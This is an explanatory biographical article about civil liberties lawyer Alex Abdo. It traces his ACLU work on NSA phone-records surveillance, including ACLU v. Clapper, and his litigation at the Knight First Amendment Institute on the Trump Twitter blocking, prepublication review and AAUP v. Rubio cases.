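# Alex Abdo: from ACLU surveillance litigation to litigation director of the Knight First Amendment Institute

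## Education, ACLU years and the move to the Knight Institute

Alex Abdo is an American civil liberties lawyer and the litigation director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a nonprofit that defends freedom of speech and the press through lawsuits, research and public education. Before joining the Institute in 2017, he worked for eight years at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). While there, he argued the 2015 appeal in *ACLU v. Clapper* that ended in a ruling against the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

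Abdo was still litigation director in late 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's staff biography, *Alex Abdo*, listed him in that role in October, and on November 12 the institute named him as one of four lawyers on a new amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the court. The brief supported the Council on American–Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, against a Florida law that lets state officials designate nonprofits as domestic terrorist organizations. It compared the law to Southern states' campaigns against the NAACP in the 1950s and 1960s. A federal district court had already declined to pause the designations, and the group was asking an appeals court for immediate relief.

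The Institute is named after the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech, the press, assembly and petition. The amendment does not bind private companies, so a social media company that deletes a post does not violate it. Much of Abdo's earlier work also involved the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. In a 2015 public discussion, recounted in Columbia Law School's *Litigating Bulk Surveillance* (2015), he compared the phone-records program to the general warrants that British officials had used to search and seize property in the American colonies. Anger at those warrants led to the Fourth Amendment.

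Surveillance can raise problems under both amendments, because people who think the government is watching them may stop speaking freely. Lawyers call this self-censorship a chilling effect, and fear of punishment for lawful speech can also cause it. A lawsuit that the Institute helped file in March 2026 is based partly on such an effect. It concerns a federal immigration policy that exposes noncitizens who study social media platforms, or who work on online safety, to visa denials, detention and deportation. Some researchers have cut back their work or withdrawn from public advocacy out of fear, according to the plaintiff's lawyers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The government has described the policy as a way to combat censorship of Americans online. In July 2026 the court stayed the policy while the case continues.

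A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that a court can remedy. Fear alone is usually not enough, and standing is especially hard to show for people who challenge secret programs, since they often cannot prove that the government watched them.

### Education and the ACLU

Abdo earned a biology degree at Yale and then went to Harvard Law School. He interned at the ACLU during both of his law school summers, working on civil rights issues that arose after the September 11 attacks. He told students at Columbia in 2015 that surveillance was a smaller part of that work than it later became, because so little about it was public. The New York Times did not report the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping until December 2005.

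This recollection makes it hard to determine when he earned his law degree. Columbia Law School described him in November 2015 as seven years out of law school, which suggests he graduated in 2008. But if both summers came before December 2005, he would have graduated in 2006 at the latest. The Institute and the ACLU don't give the year in their biographies of him.

After Harvard he clerked for two federal judges, Barbara Lynn of the Northern District of Texas, a trial court, and Rosemary Barkett of the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which reviews the decisions of trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Law clerks research the law for a judge and help draft opinions. Abdo and his colleagues filed their brief on the Florida law in the Eleventh Circuit in 2026.

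He then returned to the ACLU in about 2009, counting back eight years from 2017, and worked in its National Security Project. Lawyers there challenged powers the government claimed in the name of counterterrorism, including surveillance, detention without trial and targeted killing. According to the ACLU, Abdo's cases involved the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers after September 11; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs spying on foreign agents inside the United States; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many economic sanctions. He also worked on the treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, in Afghanistan and Iraq, and in a Navy brig in South Carolina. Surveillance was only part of his early practice, but it came to dominate his public profile after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents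 about the agency's programs.

In the summer of 2014 Abdo moved from the ACLU's National Security Project to its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project. The ACLU of Texas, which republished his articles, credited him as an attorney with the old project on July 11 and with the new one on September 1. He kept his surveillance cases. A speaker biography from that year, the ISSA LA Security Summit's *Alex Abdo*, lists him in the new project and as still counsel in the challenges to the phone-records program and to the FISA Amendments Act, a 2008 law that expanded the government's power to intercept international communications.

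The ACLU's biography of Abdo doesn't explain the move, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the most likely reason is that his cases had become technology cases. The ACLU says the project aims to protect free expression, expand people's control over their personal information, and make sure that advances in science and technology enhance civil liberties. The project's director, Ben Wizner, had been Snowden's principal legal adviser since July 2013. Abdo soon began writing about subjects beyond the NSA. In October 2014 he published an article on data security, and in February 2015 he published one on the ACLU's defense of encryption before the United Nations. He was a senior staff attorney by the time he left the ACLU.

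At the 2015 discussion, Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the Bush administration, asked Abdo how he had come to litigate such a prominent case so early in his career. "By accident," Abdo answered. He said that getting a job at the ACLU felt like winning the lottery, and that he had stayed long enough to work on a set of issues. He had no formal technical training but had always enjoyed learning about technology and programming. His work on surveillance was more accidental than his job at the ACLU. He had chosen the ACLU twice as a student and returned after his clerkships, but he could hardly have planned on the Snowden disclosures.

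### The founding of the Knight Institute

Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a major funder of journalism, announced the Institute on May 17, 2016. Each promised $5 million for operating costs and $25 million for an endowment, $60 million in all, as Jonathan Peters reported in CJR's *Knight, Columbia commit $60 million to launch digital-era First Amendment center* (2016). The Institute is a separate nonprofit corporation. Columbia's president, Lee Bollinger, a First Amendment scholar, told Peters that he would have no formal position there, but he later chaired its board.

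Newspapers and broadcasters had paid for many of the lawsuits that shaped First Amendment law, but by 2016 many could no longer afford to. The founders began their case for a new organization with this problem. In a Knight survey published in April 2016, 53 percent of editors agreed that news organizations would no longer sue in defense of First Amendment rights, and 65 percent thought the industry was less able to litigate than it had been ten years earlier. The survey measured editors' beliefs, not the number of suits that news organizations declined to bring, but it shows that people inside the industry saw the gap that Bollinger wanted to fill. He told Peters that newer media companies might have the money but "not yet the ethos."

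Bollinger also thought that courts would soon have to settle how free speech principles apply to new technology. His examples were government surveillance, the regulation of social media, mass releases of classified information and the "right to be forgotten," a person's claim to have old information about them removed from view. Other nonprofits, law firms and law school clinics already worked on First Amendment cases, but Bollinger hoped the Institute would stand out by combining scholarship with litigation.

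The Knight Institute's first director, Jameel Jaffer, arrived in the fall of 2016. He had been a lawyer at the ACLU since 2002, rising to deputy legal director. He led or co-led the teams that obtained the Bush administration's "torture memos" and the Obama administration's "drone memos," according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jameel Jaffer*. Both sets of memos came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Columbia Magazine reported when he took the job that he had also challenged Patriot Act gag orders and the denial of visas to foreign scholars over their political views.

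The small new organization filed for incorporation in November 2016, and its board first met a few months later. Its first lawsuit followed soon after, as Jaffer recalled in *You Say It's Your Birthday* on the Institute's fifth anniversary.

Jaffer and Abdo already knew each other's work well from the ACLU, where Jaffer eventually oversaw all of the organization's work on free speech, privacy, technology and national security, according to Sunshine Week, an open-government initiative. That included both of the projects in which Abdo served. Jaffer also co-led the team in the phone-records case. Abdo followed him to Columbia in 2017 as a senior staff attorney, working on many of the same subjects. The ACLU and the Institute jointly continued the challenge to Upstream surveillance, the NSA's scanning of international communications as they cross the internet backbone inside the United States.

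On March 6, 2019, the Institute made Abdo its first litigation director. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's press release, *Alex Abdo Appointed Knight Institute's First Litigation Director* (2019), Jaffer called him a talented litigator and communicator with a good sense of where the organization needed to go. Jaffer also said that Abdo had contributed to "virtually all of the significant decisions" of the previous two years. If so, the title partly recognized a role he already had.

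Abdo announced that the Institute would start projects on surveillance on social media, national-security censorship and digital journalism. His later work fits that plan reasonably well. He has challenged prepublication review, which requires former intelligence employees to submit manuscripts to the government before publishing, and the legal threats that social media platforms have made against researchers who study them. Other cases would have been hard to foresee in 2019, such as *AAUP v. Rubio*, which concerns the deportation of students and faculty for pro-Palestinian speech.

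### What a litigation director does

A litigation director at an organization like the Knight First Amendment Institute decides with colleagues which cases to bring, for whom and on what legal theory. The director also supervises the briefs and sometimes argues in court. Choosing cases matters more than at an ordinary law firm, where clients arrive with their own disputes. The Institute's *Litigation* states a preference for cases that could establish new legal principles, especially where new technology is involved, and for cases that can draw on the Institute's own research. Lawsuits that raise settled legal questions for sympathetic clients may be worth bringing, but they are not the Institute's purpose.

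In October 2026 the Institute and a Yale Law School clinic filed *Roth v. Trump*, a challenge to the president's policy of excluding journalists from the White House over reporting that he calls false. CNN, MS NOW and Politico had already won an order restoring their access to the press facilities. The Institute sued on behalf of six people who rely on White House reporting, including a historian and a high school civics teacher, and asked the court to protect the whole press corps. Suing for readers allows a broader claim about the public's right to independent news. It probably also makes standing easier for the government to contest, since a reader's injury is less direct than that of a reporter who has lost a press pass.

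The Institute did not list Abdo among the lawyers on *Roth*. It credits him with involvement in the "conception and litigation" of most of its legal challenges, but this does not specify his role in any particular case. Records of who signed the briefs and who argued in court are better evidence of that.

In November 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Staff* page listed Abdo's colleagues Ramya Krishnan and Carrie DeCell as senior staff attorneys, and Katie Fallow and Scott Wilkens as senior counsel. By October 2026, Fallow was deputy litigation director, and she was one of the lawyers on *Roth*.

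Columbia Law School's *Alex Abdo* lists him as a lecturer in law at the school. When he spoke there in 2015, while still an ACLU lawyer, he suggested that students interested in surveillance litigation take a computer programming class, but said learning to write was more important.

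## Surveillance and secrecy cases begun at the ACLU

In the phone-records case, Abdo and his colleagues argued that the government breaks the law when it collects everyone's call records, whatever limits it later places on their use. *Reply Brief for Plaintiffs–Appellants* (Dunn, Eisenburg and colleagues, April 2014), on which Abdo was one of seven lawyers, argues that people are injured when their records enter a government database, even if no analyst ever looks at them. The government had argued that nobody could sue until an analyst reviewed their records. The lawyers answered that this rule would let the government copy every email and log every person's movements without having to justify it in court.

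The position leaves room for targeted surveillance. At the appeal hearing, Abdo suggested that phone companies keep the records and the government obtain particular ones with valid subpoenas, an alternative the ACLU could accept. Judge Robert Sack recalled this suggestion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

### The Verizon order and the lawsuit

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret order that Snowden had leaked. It came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government surveillance requests in secret, usually without hearing from an opposing side. The order required a Verizon business unit to give the NSA the records of all calls on its network, including local ones, every day from April 25 to July 19. Call records, also known as metadata, show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what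 anyone said. The government then acknowledged that it had collected such records in bulk since May 2006. It cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation.

The ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued on June 11. It claimed that the program went beyond what Section 215 allowed and violated the First and Fourth Amendments. The ACLU could use the leaked order to show that the government had taken its records.

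William Pauley, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case on December 27. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, Pauley (2013) agreed that the ACLU had standing but held that Congress had implicitly barred phone customers from suing under Section 215. He added that the ACLU would lose anyway, because the statute authorized the program and the Constitution allowed it. Within weeks of that decision, Richard Leon, a judge in Washington, reached a different conclusion in a similar case.

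### How far a query could reach

NSA analysts had to start each search of the database from a "seed," a phone number that officials reasonably suspected was linked to a foreign terrorist organization. The first "hop" returned every number in direct contact with the seed. The second returned every number in contact with those, and the third repeated the step from the second hop's results.

Suppose that every phone number has been in contact with 100 others and that none of these contacts overlap. One hop from a single seed reaches 100 numbers, two hops reach another 10,000, and three hops another million. In practice, friends and relatives share many contacts, which lowers the total, while a telemarketer's number connects thousands of strangers, which raises it. NSA technicians could block some of these high-volume numbers.

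The NSA queried fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. It also shared far fewer phone numbers than it searched, sending the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers between May 2006 and May 2009. The government saw these figures as evidence of restraint, while the ACLU saw them as evidence that little of the database had anything to do with terrorism.

In January 2014, President Obama cut the limit from three hops to two, which in the example above removes a million numbers and leaves about 10,000. He also required a surveillance court judge, rather than an NSA official, to approve each seed.

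### The government's case and Abdo's reply

The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their Fourth Amendment privacy in information they hand to a company. The leading case was *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which Baltimore police, without a warrant, had asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed from home. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers know they are giving those numbers to the phone company. Pauley reasoned that if one customer has no protected privacy in such records, collecting millions of customers' records is not a search either. He wrote that only the Supreme Court could overrule *Smith*, and that it had not done so.

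The surveillance court's approval also counted in the government's favor. By late 2013, fifteen of its judges had found the program lawful a total of 35 times. But these judges heard only from the government, and Pauley himself thought hearing from only one side was a poor way to interpret statutes.

Pauley also considered the call-records program's claimed value against terrorism, writing that "This blunt tool only works because it collects everything." Before September 11, the NSA intercepted seven calls from one of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. It could not see his phone number and wrongly concluded that he was abroad, when he was living in San Diego. Call records might have corrected the mistake. Pauley also cited three later plots, including Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, in which a Section 215 query turned up an accomplice's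 previously unknown number.

These examples are weaker than they first appear, because in all three plots other surveillance had produced the first lead and analysts used the call records to fill in connections. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and a review group appointed by Obama looked for cases in which bulk collection had been essential and found little or no evidence of any. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who testified for the ACLU, explained that the government could follow a suspect's contacts for up to three hops by sending targeted demands to phone companies. Pauley answered that the Fourth Amendment does not require the government to choose the least intrusive method.

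The ACLU's lawyers tried to confine *Smith* to its facts, arguing that it involved one suspect over several days, not a whole country indefinitely. They pointed out that callers hand the content of their conversations to a phone company too, and even the government agreed that the Fourth Amendment protects that.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer crime, had a good reply to the broader claim that metadata is as revealing as content. In *Thoughts on the CA2 Argument on Section 215 in ACLU v. Clapper*, Kerr (2014) pointed out that colleges used to send acceptances in thick envelopes and rejections in thin ones, but nobody thought that looking at the envelope was the same as opening it. The analogy works well for a single letter but less well for years of call records, from which a computer can work out a person's religion, illnesses and love affairs.

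In court, Abdo argued that if *Smith* controlled the case, the Constitution would not require any of the limits on queries, and the government could store the records forever and search them for any reason. At Columbia in November 2015, he predicted that the limits would not survive the next terrorist attack and said the law should therefore strictly limit what the government acquires in the first place, according to Columbia Law School. The prediction is hard to test. Congress loosened surveillance law after September 11, but Obama tightened these limits in 2014, in a calmer period and after public criticism. The legal argument is stronger because it follows from the government's own theory and does not depend on anyone's future behavior.

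### The ruling on "relevant"

Abdo argued the appeal on September 2, 2014, before Judges Sack, Gerard Lynch and Vernon Broderick. He told them the government's legal theory was a "road map" to a world of routine mass collection, according to NDTV's *Appeals Court Grills US Lawyer on NSA Phone Collection*. Lynch seemed to share Abdo's concern. He asked the government's lawyer, Stuart Delery, why the same reasoning would not cover bank and credit card records, according to emptywheel's *"What Else Haven't You Let Us Know?" 2nd Circuit Asks DOJ* (2014). Sack noted that the public knew about the program only because of Snowden, and asked Delery what else the government had not revealed.

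The judges pressed Abdo as well. Lynch suggested that Verizon could misuse the same data, for example by telling an anti-abortion group who had called a reproductive clinic. Abdo replied that statutes regulate what phone companies can do with customer records, Courthouse News reported. But Kerr noted that one of the statutes discussed at the hearing, the Stored Communications Act, lets companies give such records to anyone except a government entity. Kerr also thought that Abdo had no good answer when Lynch asked whether authorization by Congress would affect the constitutional question.

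On May 7, 2015, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the ACLU. Lynch's opinion accepted Abdo's argument about injury, at least for standing. The ACLU could sue because the government had its records, whether or not anyone had read them. The court also rejected Pauley's view that Congress had barred the suit.

It then turned to the text of Section 215, which let the government demand only things "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)." Lynch agreed with the government that Congress had borrowed this standard from grand jury subpoenas, where "relevant" is read broadly. Courts had upheld very broad subpoenas, including one for more than two years of Western Union money orders over $1,000 from Kansas City. But even those subpoenas were limited by the facts of an investigation or by a period of time. The phone-records orders had neither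 limit, and they covered calls that nobody had made yet.

The government admitted that most of the records had no direct connection to terrorism, but argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts might someday find something relevant in it. Lynch thought this made the words "authorized investigation" meaningless, since the government could not name a particular investigation to which everyone's records were relevant. The government's argument also defeated the exception for threat assessments, which are FBI inquiries that agents can open without specific evidence. If agents could not use Section 215 for an assessment with a defined purpose, they could hardly use it to store records before any inquiry began. The government's argument would also let it collect everyone's medical and financial records.

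The government also argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Lynch answered that many members did not know about it. Those who did could read a classified summary only in a secure room, without their staff, and in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the summary with other representatives.

The judges left the Fourth Amendment question undecided because they had already found that the statute did not authorize the program. They also had reason to wait, since Section 215 was due to expire on June 1 and the Supreme Court's position was unsettled. Lynch wrote that a considered judgment by Congress about what is reasonable would carry weight with the court. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices had suggested that long-term GPS tracking could violate the Fourth Amendment even if police never touched the suspect's car. For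 similar reasons, the Second Circuit declined to order an immediate halt to the program. Abdo had won on statutory grounds, so Congress could still undo the victory by passing a clearer law.

### What Congress changed

Section 215 briefly expired on June 1, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned the bulk collection of call records and required targeted demands based on suspicion. The Second Circuit's ruling probably helped the bill pass, but a House committee had approved the bill a week before the ruling. The new law left the old wording of Section 215 in force for 180 days. The government asked the surveillance court to restart bulk collection for that period, and on June 29 a judge agreed, despite the Second Circuit's decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*.

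The ACLU went back to the Second Circuit to ask it to stop the program. "The Constitution doesn't have a grace period," Abdo said in the ACLU's announcement. The court let collection continue until November 28. That month, Abdo was still concerned about what the government could do with the records it already had.

Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but lawmakers could not agree on broader changes, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The provision was still expired a year later, when Liu (2021) reviewed its history for Congress in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

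### Two defeats over internet and international surveillance

The ACLU had less success against the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which Jaffer argued in the Supreme Court, human rights groups and others challenged the law because they regularly communicated with people abroad whom the government might target. The Court held that they lacked standing. It reasoned that they would be injured only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law rather than another power, got the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' messages, and caught the plaintiffs' own messages among them. The Court also held that the money the plaintiffs had spent to avoid surveillance did not give them standing, because they had spent it out of fear of a hypothetical harm.

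The Supreme Court decided *Amnesty* about three months before Snowden's first disclosure, reversing Lynch and Sack, who had both ruled for the plaintiffs. In the 2015 phone-records case, the two judges could easily distinguish *Amnesty* because the Verizon order meant the ACLU did not have to guess whether the government had its records.

Abdo took *Wikimedia v. NSA*, the challenge to Upstream surveillance, with him to the Knight Institute. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was the lead plaintiff. Upstream, which also relies on the 2008 law, is more intrusive than the phone-records program in one respect, since the NSA scans the content of messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence, and sometimes end a lawsuit, to protect national security. A federal appeals court ended the case on that ground in 2021, and the Supreme Court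 declined to hear it in 2023.

The government's best argument for the privilege is that confirming whose messages it intercepts, and how, would help foreign targets avoid surveillance. But the privilege can also prevent courts from reviewing a program that the public already knows a good deal about. The government's ability to keep evidence out of court in *Wikimedia* is harder for a challenger to overcome than the plaintiffs' lack of evidence in *Amnesty*, because another leak may not be enough.

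Congress has since let Section 702, the main provision of the 2008 law, lapse. The House failed to extend it on June 11, 2026, but surveillance can continue through March 2027 because the surveillance court had already approved it, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). In mid-July lawmakers seemed in no hurry to renew it, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported.

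### Detainees, government records, encryption and anonymity

Abdo's other ACLU work is harder to assess. The Knight First Amendment Institute says he was at the forefront of litigation on the abuse of detainees in US custody, government transparency, encryption and anonymous speech online, but neither it nor the ACLU names the cases. His articles give some indication of his work on government records. In September 2014, for example, he wrote about new documents on what he called one of the NSA's most powerful tools. None of this shows which arguments were his or how the cases ended, so the phone-records appeal is still by far the best evidence of what he did at the ACLU.

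### From the Fourth Amendment to the First

The Second Circuit had not reached the ACLU's First Amendment claim either. Abdo (2017) returned to the subject after he joined the Knight Institute. In *Why Rely on the Fourth Amendment To Do the Work of the First?*, published in the Yale Law Journal's online Forum, he argued that courts should test surveillance under both the First and Fourth Amendments. Judges usually ask only whether a search is reasonable under the Fourth and, if it is, tend to assume that it does not violate free speech.

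Abdo thought this was a mistake because the amendments protect different things. Political dissent needs privacy early on, when people are still testing their ideas on a few friends. The chilling effect can begin then and can even keep people from looking things up. He cited a 2013 PEN American Center survey in which 16 percent of American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, and a study by Jonathon Penney that found a sharp drop in views of certain Wikipedia articles after the Snowden disclosures. Penney's evidence is more persuasive because it measures what people did rather than what they remember doing.

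Under the Fourth Amendment's third-party doctrine, a person may have no claim to records that a company holds. But in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court used the First Amendment to stop Alabama from forcing the NAACP to name its members, because exposure would frighten people away. Abdo wanted judges to apply the same reasoning to surveillance.

He also argued that Fourth Amendment law often fails to account for harms that accumulate. Some courts have held that people have no privacy in the address of one website they visit, and therefore none in a list of every site they visit. First Amendment law gives more weight to cumulative effects and to the chilling effect on people who are not in court. It is also stricter, because if surveillance substantially burdened speech, the government would have to show an important interest and use narrowly tailored means. For example, police might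 be able to track protesters' phones to investigate a serious felony, but not jaywalking.

Abdo's main example was *Carpenter v. United States*, a case about cellphone location records that was then before the Supreme Court. The Knight First Amendment Institute represented technology experts in the case. Their brief relied on the Fourth Amendment, a sensible choice for that case, though Abdo thought the approach inadequate on its own. As Rozenshtein explained in *Fourth Amendment Reasonableness After Carpenter*, the Court went on to require a warrant for certain kinds of data held by third parties. The ruling weakened one of Abdo's reasons for turning to the First Amendment, but it did not eliminate the third-party doctrine.

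The best objection to his proposal is that police could not easily apply it. An officer can learn when a search needs a warrant, but would find it much harder to judge in advance whether tracking a particular suspect would chill other people's speech and whether a less intrusive method would work. Abdo raised this objection himself and expected judges to solve it by making rules for whole categories of surveillance. He pointed to the federal wiretap law, which already requires officers to explain why other methods have failed or would fail. That model is workable for unusually invasive tools, though Abdo conceded that narrow tailoring would bring some uncertainty. Applying it to routine requests for records would probably bring much more, since investigators often make those requests before they know what a case is about.

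## Speech and secrecy cases against the government at the Knight Institute

In July 2017, the year Abdo arrived, the Institute and seven Twitter users sued President Trump for blocking the seven after they criticized him in replies to his tweets. While logged in, a blocked user could not read the president's tweets or reply to them directly.

### Trump's Twitter account

The claim relied on the idea of a public forum. Streets and parks are the traditional examples, but the government can also create a forum by opening another space for public speech. Officials may set neutral rules there, such as time limits, but they may not exclude people for their opinions. The Institute argued that Trump had created a forum in the replies beneath his tweets, where anyone with a Twitter account could normally respond. It also had to show that he was acting as president, not as a private individual, when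 he blocked people.

The government answered that Trump had opened the account in 2009, before he took office, and that blocking was a feature Twitter gave every user. It also argued that the account was a channel for the president's own speech, and that officials are free to choose their own message and ignore their critics.

Naomi Reice Buchwald, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2018, and the Second Circuit affirmed in July 2019. The appeals judges considered that Trump announced policies and appointments on the account, White House staff helped him run it, and the National Archives treated the tweets as official records. His tweets were government speech, but other people's replies were not. The government did not dispute that he had blocked the plaintiffs for their criticism, so little remained to decide once the court found a public forum. Buchwald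 pointed out that Trump could still ignore his critics by muting them, which would hide their replies from him but leave other people free to read them.

The victory no longer stands as precedent. Twitter banned Trump on January 8, 2021, and his term ended twelve days later, while the government's request for Supreme Court review was pending. In April the justices declared the case moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide, and vacated the Second Circuit's ruling. They often do this when a case becomes moot before they can review it, so that the losing side isn't bound by a decision it can no longer challenge.

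Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that it seemed odd to call the account a government forum when a private company could delete it. He noted that officials who rent a hotel conference room for a public hearing control the room and can't throw out critics, but officials chatting with constituents in the hotel bar can ask the hotel to remove a heckler. The comparison is helpful but does not clearly favor Trump, because he alone decided whom to block from his account, even though Twitter controlled the site as a whole.

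In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court set a new test for when an official's social media activity counts as government action. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about his family and his job on Facebook and blocked a resident who criticized the city's response to the pandemic. The Court held unanimously that an official acts for the government only if he has actual authority to speak for it on the matter and claims to use that authority in the relevant posts, so an official-looking page is not enough. Blocking can be riskier for an official than deleting a comment, because it shuts a person out of every post on the page, including the official ones.

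The new test would probably have changed the Second Circuit's reasoning more than its result. A president has authority to speak for the government on most federal matters, and Trump plainly used it when he announced policy on Twitter. A city manager whose page mixes personal and official posts has much more room to block people. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Lindke* whether a comment section is a public forum, so the Institute's central theory is still unresolved there.

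Jaffer argued the Second Circuit appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that Abdo was "involved" in the case, which is enough to call him one of the lawyers on the case but not the lead advocate.

### Prepublication review

The second case challenged prepublication review, which, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers millions of former employees of the intelligence agencies. To get access to secrets, employees sign agreements that can require them to submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives. The rules can cover novels and opinion articles as well as memoirs. Reviewers may consult other agencies before they approve a manuscript or demand cuts. An author who disagrees can negotiate, appeal within the agency or go to court, but one who publishes without approval risks losing the earnings.

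The Supreme Court approved that penalty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Court still let it take his profits because he had broken his agreement.

In April 2019, a month after Abdo became litigation director, the Institute and the ACLU sued the government on behalf of five former employees. The case, now known as *Edgar v. Haines*, is named for Timothy Edgar, a plaintiff who had worked on privacy in the intelligence agencies, and Avril Haines, who later became director of national intelligence. Another plaintiff, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited months for approval of a book about the torture of detainees.

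The plaintiffs accepted that the government could protect real secrets, but they argued that the rules on what authors had to submit and what reviewers could cut were too vague. They also objected that reviewers faced no firm deadlines and that authors had no prompt review by a judge. Courts have struck down permit systems for similar reasons. A city official who can refuse a parade permit for any reason can refuse it to his critics without admitting why. A reviewer with broad discretion could likewise delay an embarrassing book until the public lost interest.

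The government replied that these authors had accepted review in exchange for access to secrets, and that publishing a secret cannot be undone. Authors may also misjudge what is safe to publish, because a detail that looks harmless to a retired officer could identify a source when a foreign intelligence service combines it with other information.

A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case in April 2020, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit affirmed in June 2021. The appeals court agreed that the plaintiffs had standing, but it read *Snepp* to require only that the restrictions be reasonable. That test is much easier to meet than the one for censorship of the general public, and the court found the agencies' rules clear enough to pass it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022.

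*Snepp* strongly supports requiring former officers to submit their work, but it offers weaker support for the way agencies review that work, because Snepp had skipped the process entirely and the Court had little reason to consider how much discretion a reviewer should have. The Fourth Circuit's decision leaves reform mainly to Congress and the president. Abdo's list of writings includes an essay on how they could reform prepublication review, which it calls "a sweeping and broken system in need of repair."

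### How professors could sue over deportations

On March 8, 2025, federal agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a lawful permanent resident who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia. On March 25, the Institute filed *AAUP v. Rubio* on behalf of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters, and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA).

An association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing, the dispute relates to the group's purpose, and the case does not require each member to take part. The noncitizen members' injury was the chilling effect of the threat of deportation. Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor with a green card, testified that she had stopped signing open letters and attending protests. She also canceled research travel and dropped a planned article, a feminist critique of Hamas,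 the Associated Press (2025) reported.

Abdo explained the choice of plaintiffs on a Knight Institute podcast shortly before the trial. Khalil and other students were fighting their own detentions, while the associations could challenge the policy as a whole. The associations could also show that it harmed US citizens, who were losing the chance to work and argue with foreign colleagues.

Two provisions of immigration law were central to the case. The first makes noncitizens deportable if the secretary of state reasonably believes that their presence could have serious foreign policy consequences. Lawful speech can't be the reason unless the secretary personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. The second lets officials revoke a visa at their discretion and has no exception for speech. According to the trial judge's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young,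 2025), the government had used the foreign policy provision only a handful of times before 2025, and there was no evidence that it had ever done so over speech inside the United States.

### The trial

The Institute asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the policy while the case continued. William Young, a federal judge in Boston appointed by President Reagan, instead chose to hold a full trial quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The trial lasted nine days in July 2025, and Young heard 15 witnesses and admitted 250 exhibits.

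The noncitizen professors were afraid to testify. Abdo said the government had refused to promise not to retaliate against them, so the Institute asked Young to forbid retaliation, and he did.

Officials described how the government chose its targets. An intelligence office in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) received more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it considers hostile to Israel or the United States. A "Tiger Team" of analysts wrote reports on up to about 200 protesters. Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, sent cases to the State Department and testified that he had never declined to refer one. John Armstrong, the State Department's most senior consular official, could revoke a visa himself, but for green card holders he sent a recommendation to Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

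The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts, shows how little evidence the process could require. She had co-written an op-ed criticizing her university's response to student demands over Israel. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa but acknowledged that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for terrorism. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the recommendation, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026).

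Abdo's colleague Ramya Krishnan appears from the records to have argued the case, though some accounts credit Abdo. The American Association of University Professors' podcast episode *AAUP v. Rubio* calls her the lead attorney. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *AAUP Trial Transcript Day 9 part 1* (2025) lists her first and Abdo third among the plaintiffs' lawyers. She cross-examined Watson, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court to Hear Final Arguments in Case Challenging Trump’s Policy* (2025) announced that she would give the closing argument. Alexandra Conlon of Sher Tremonte, who questioned Armstrong and several other officials, also spoke for the plaintiffs that day.

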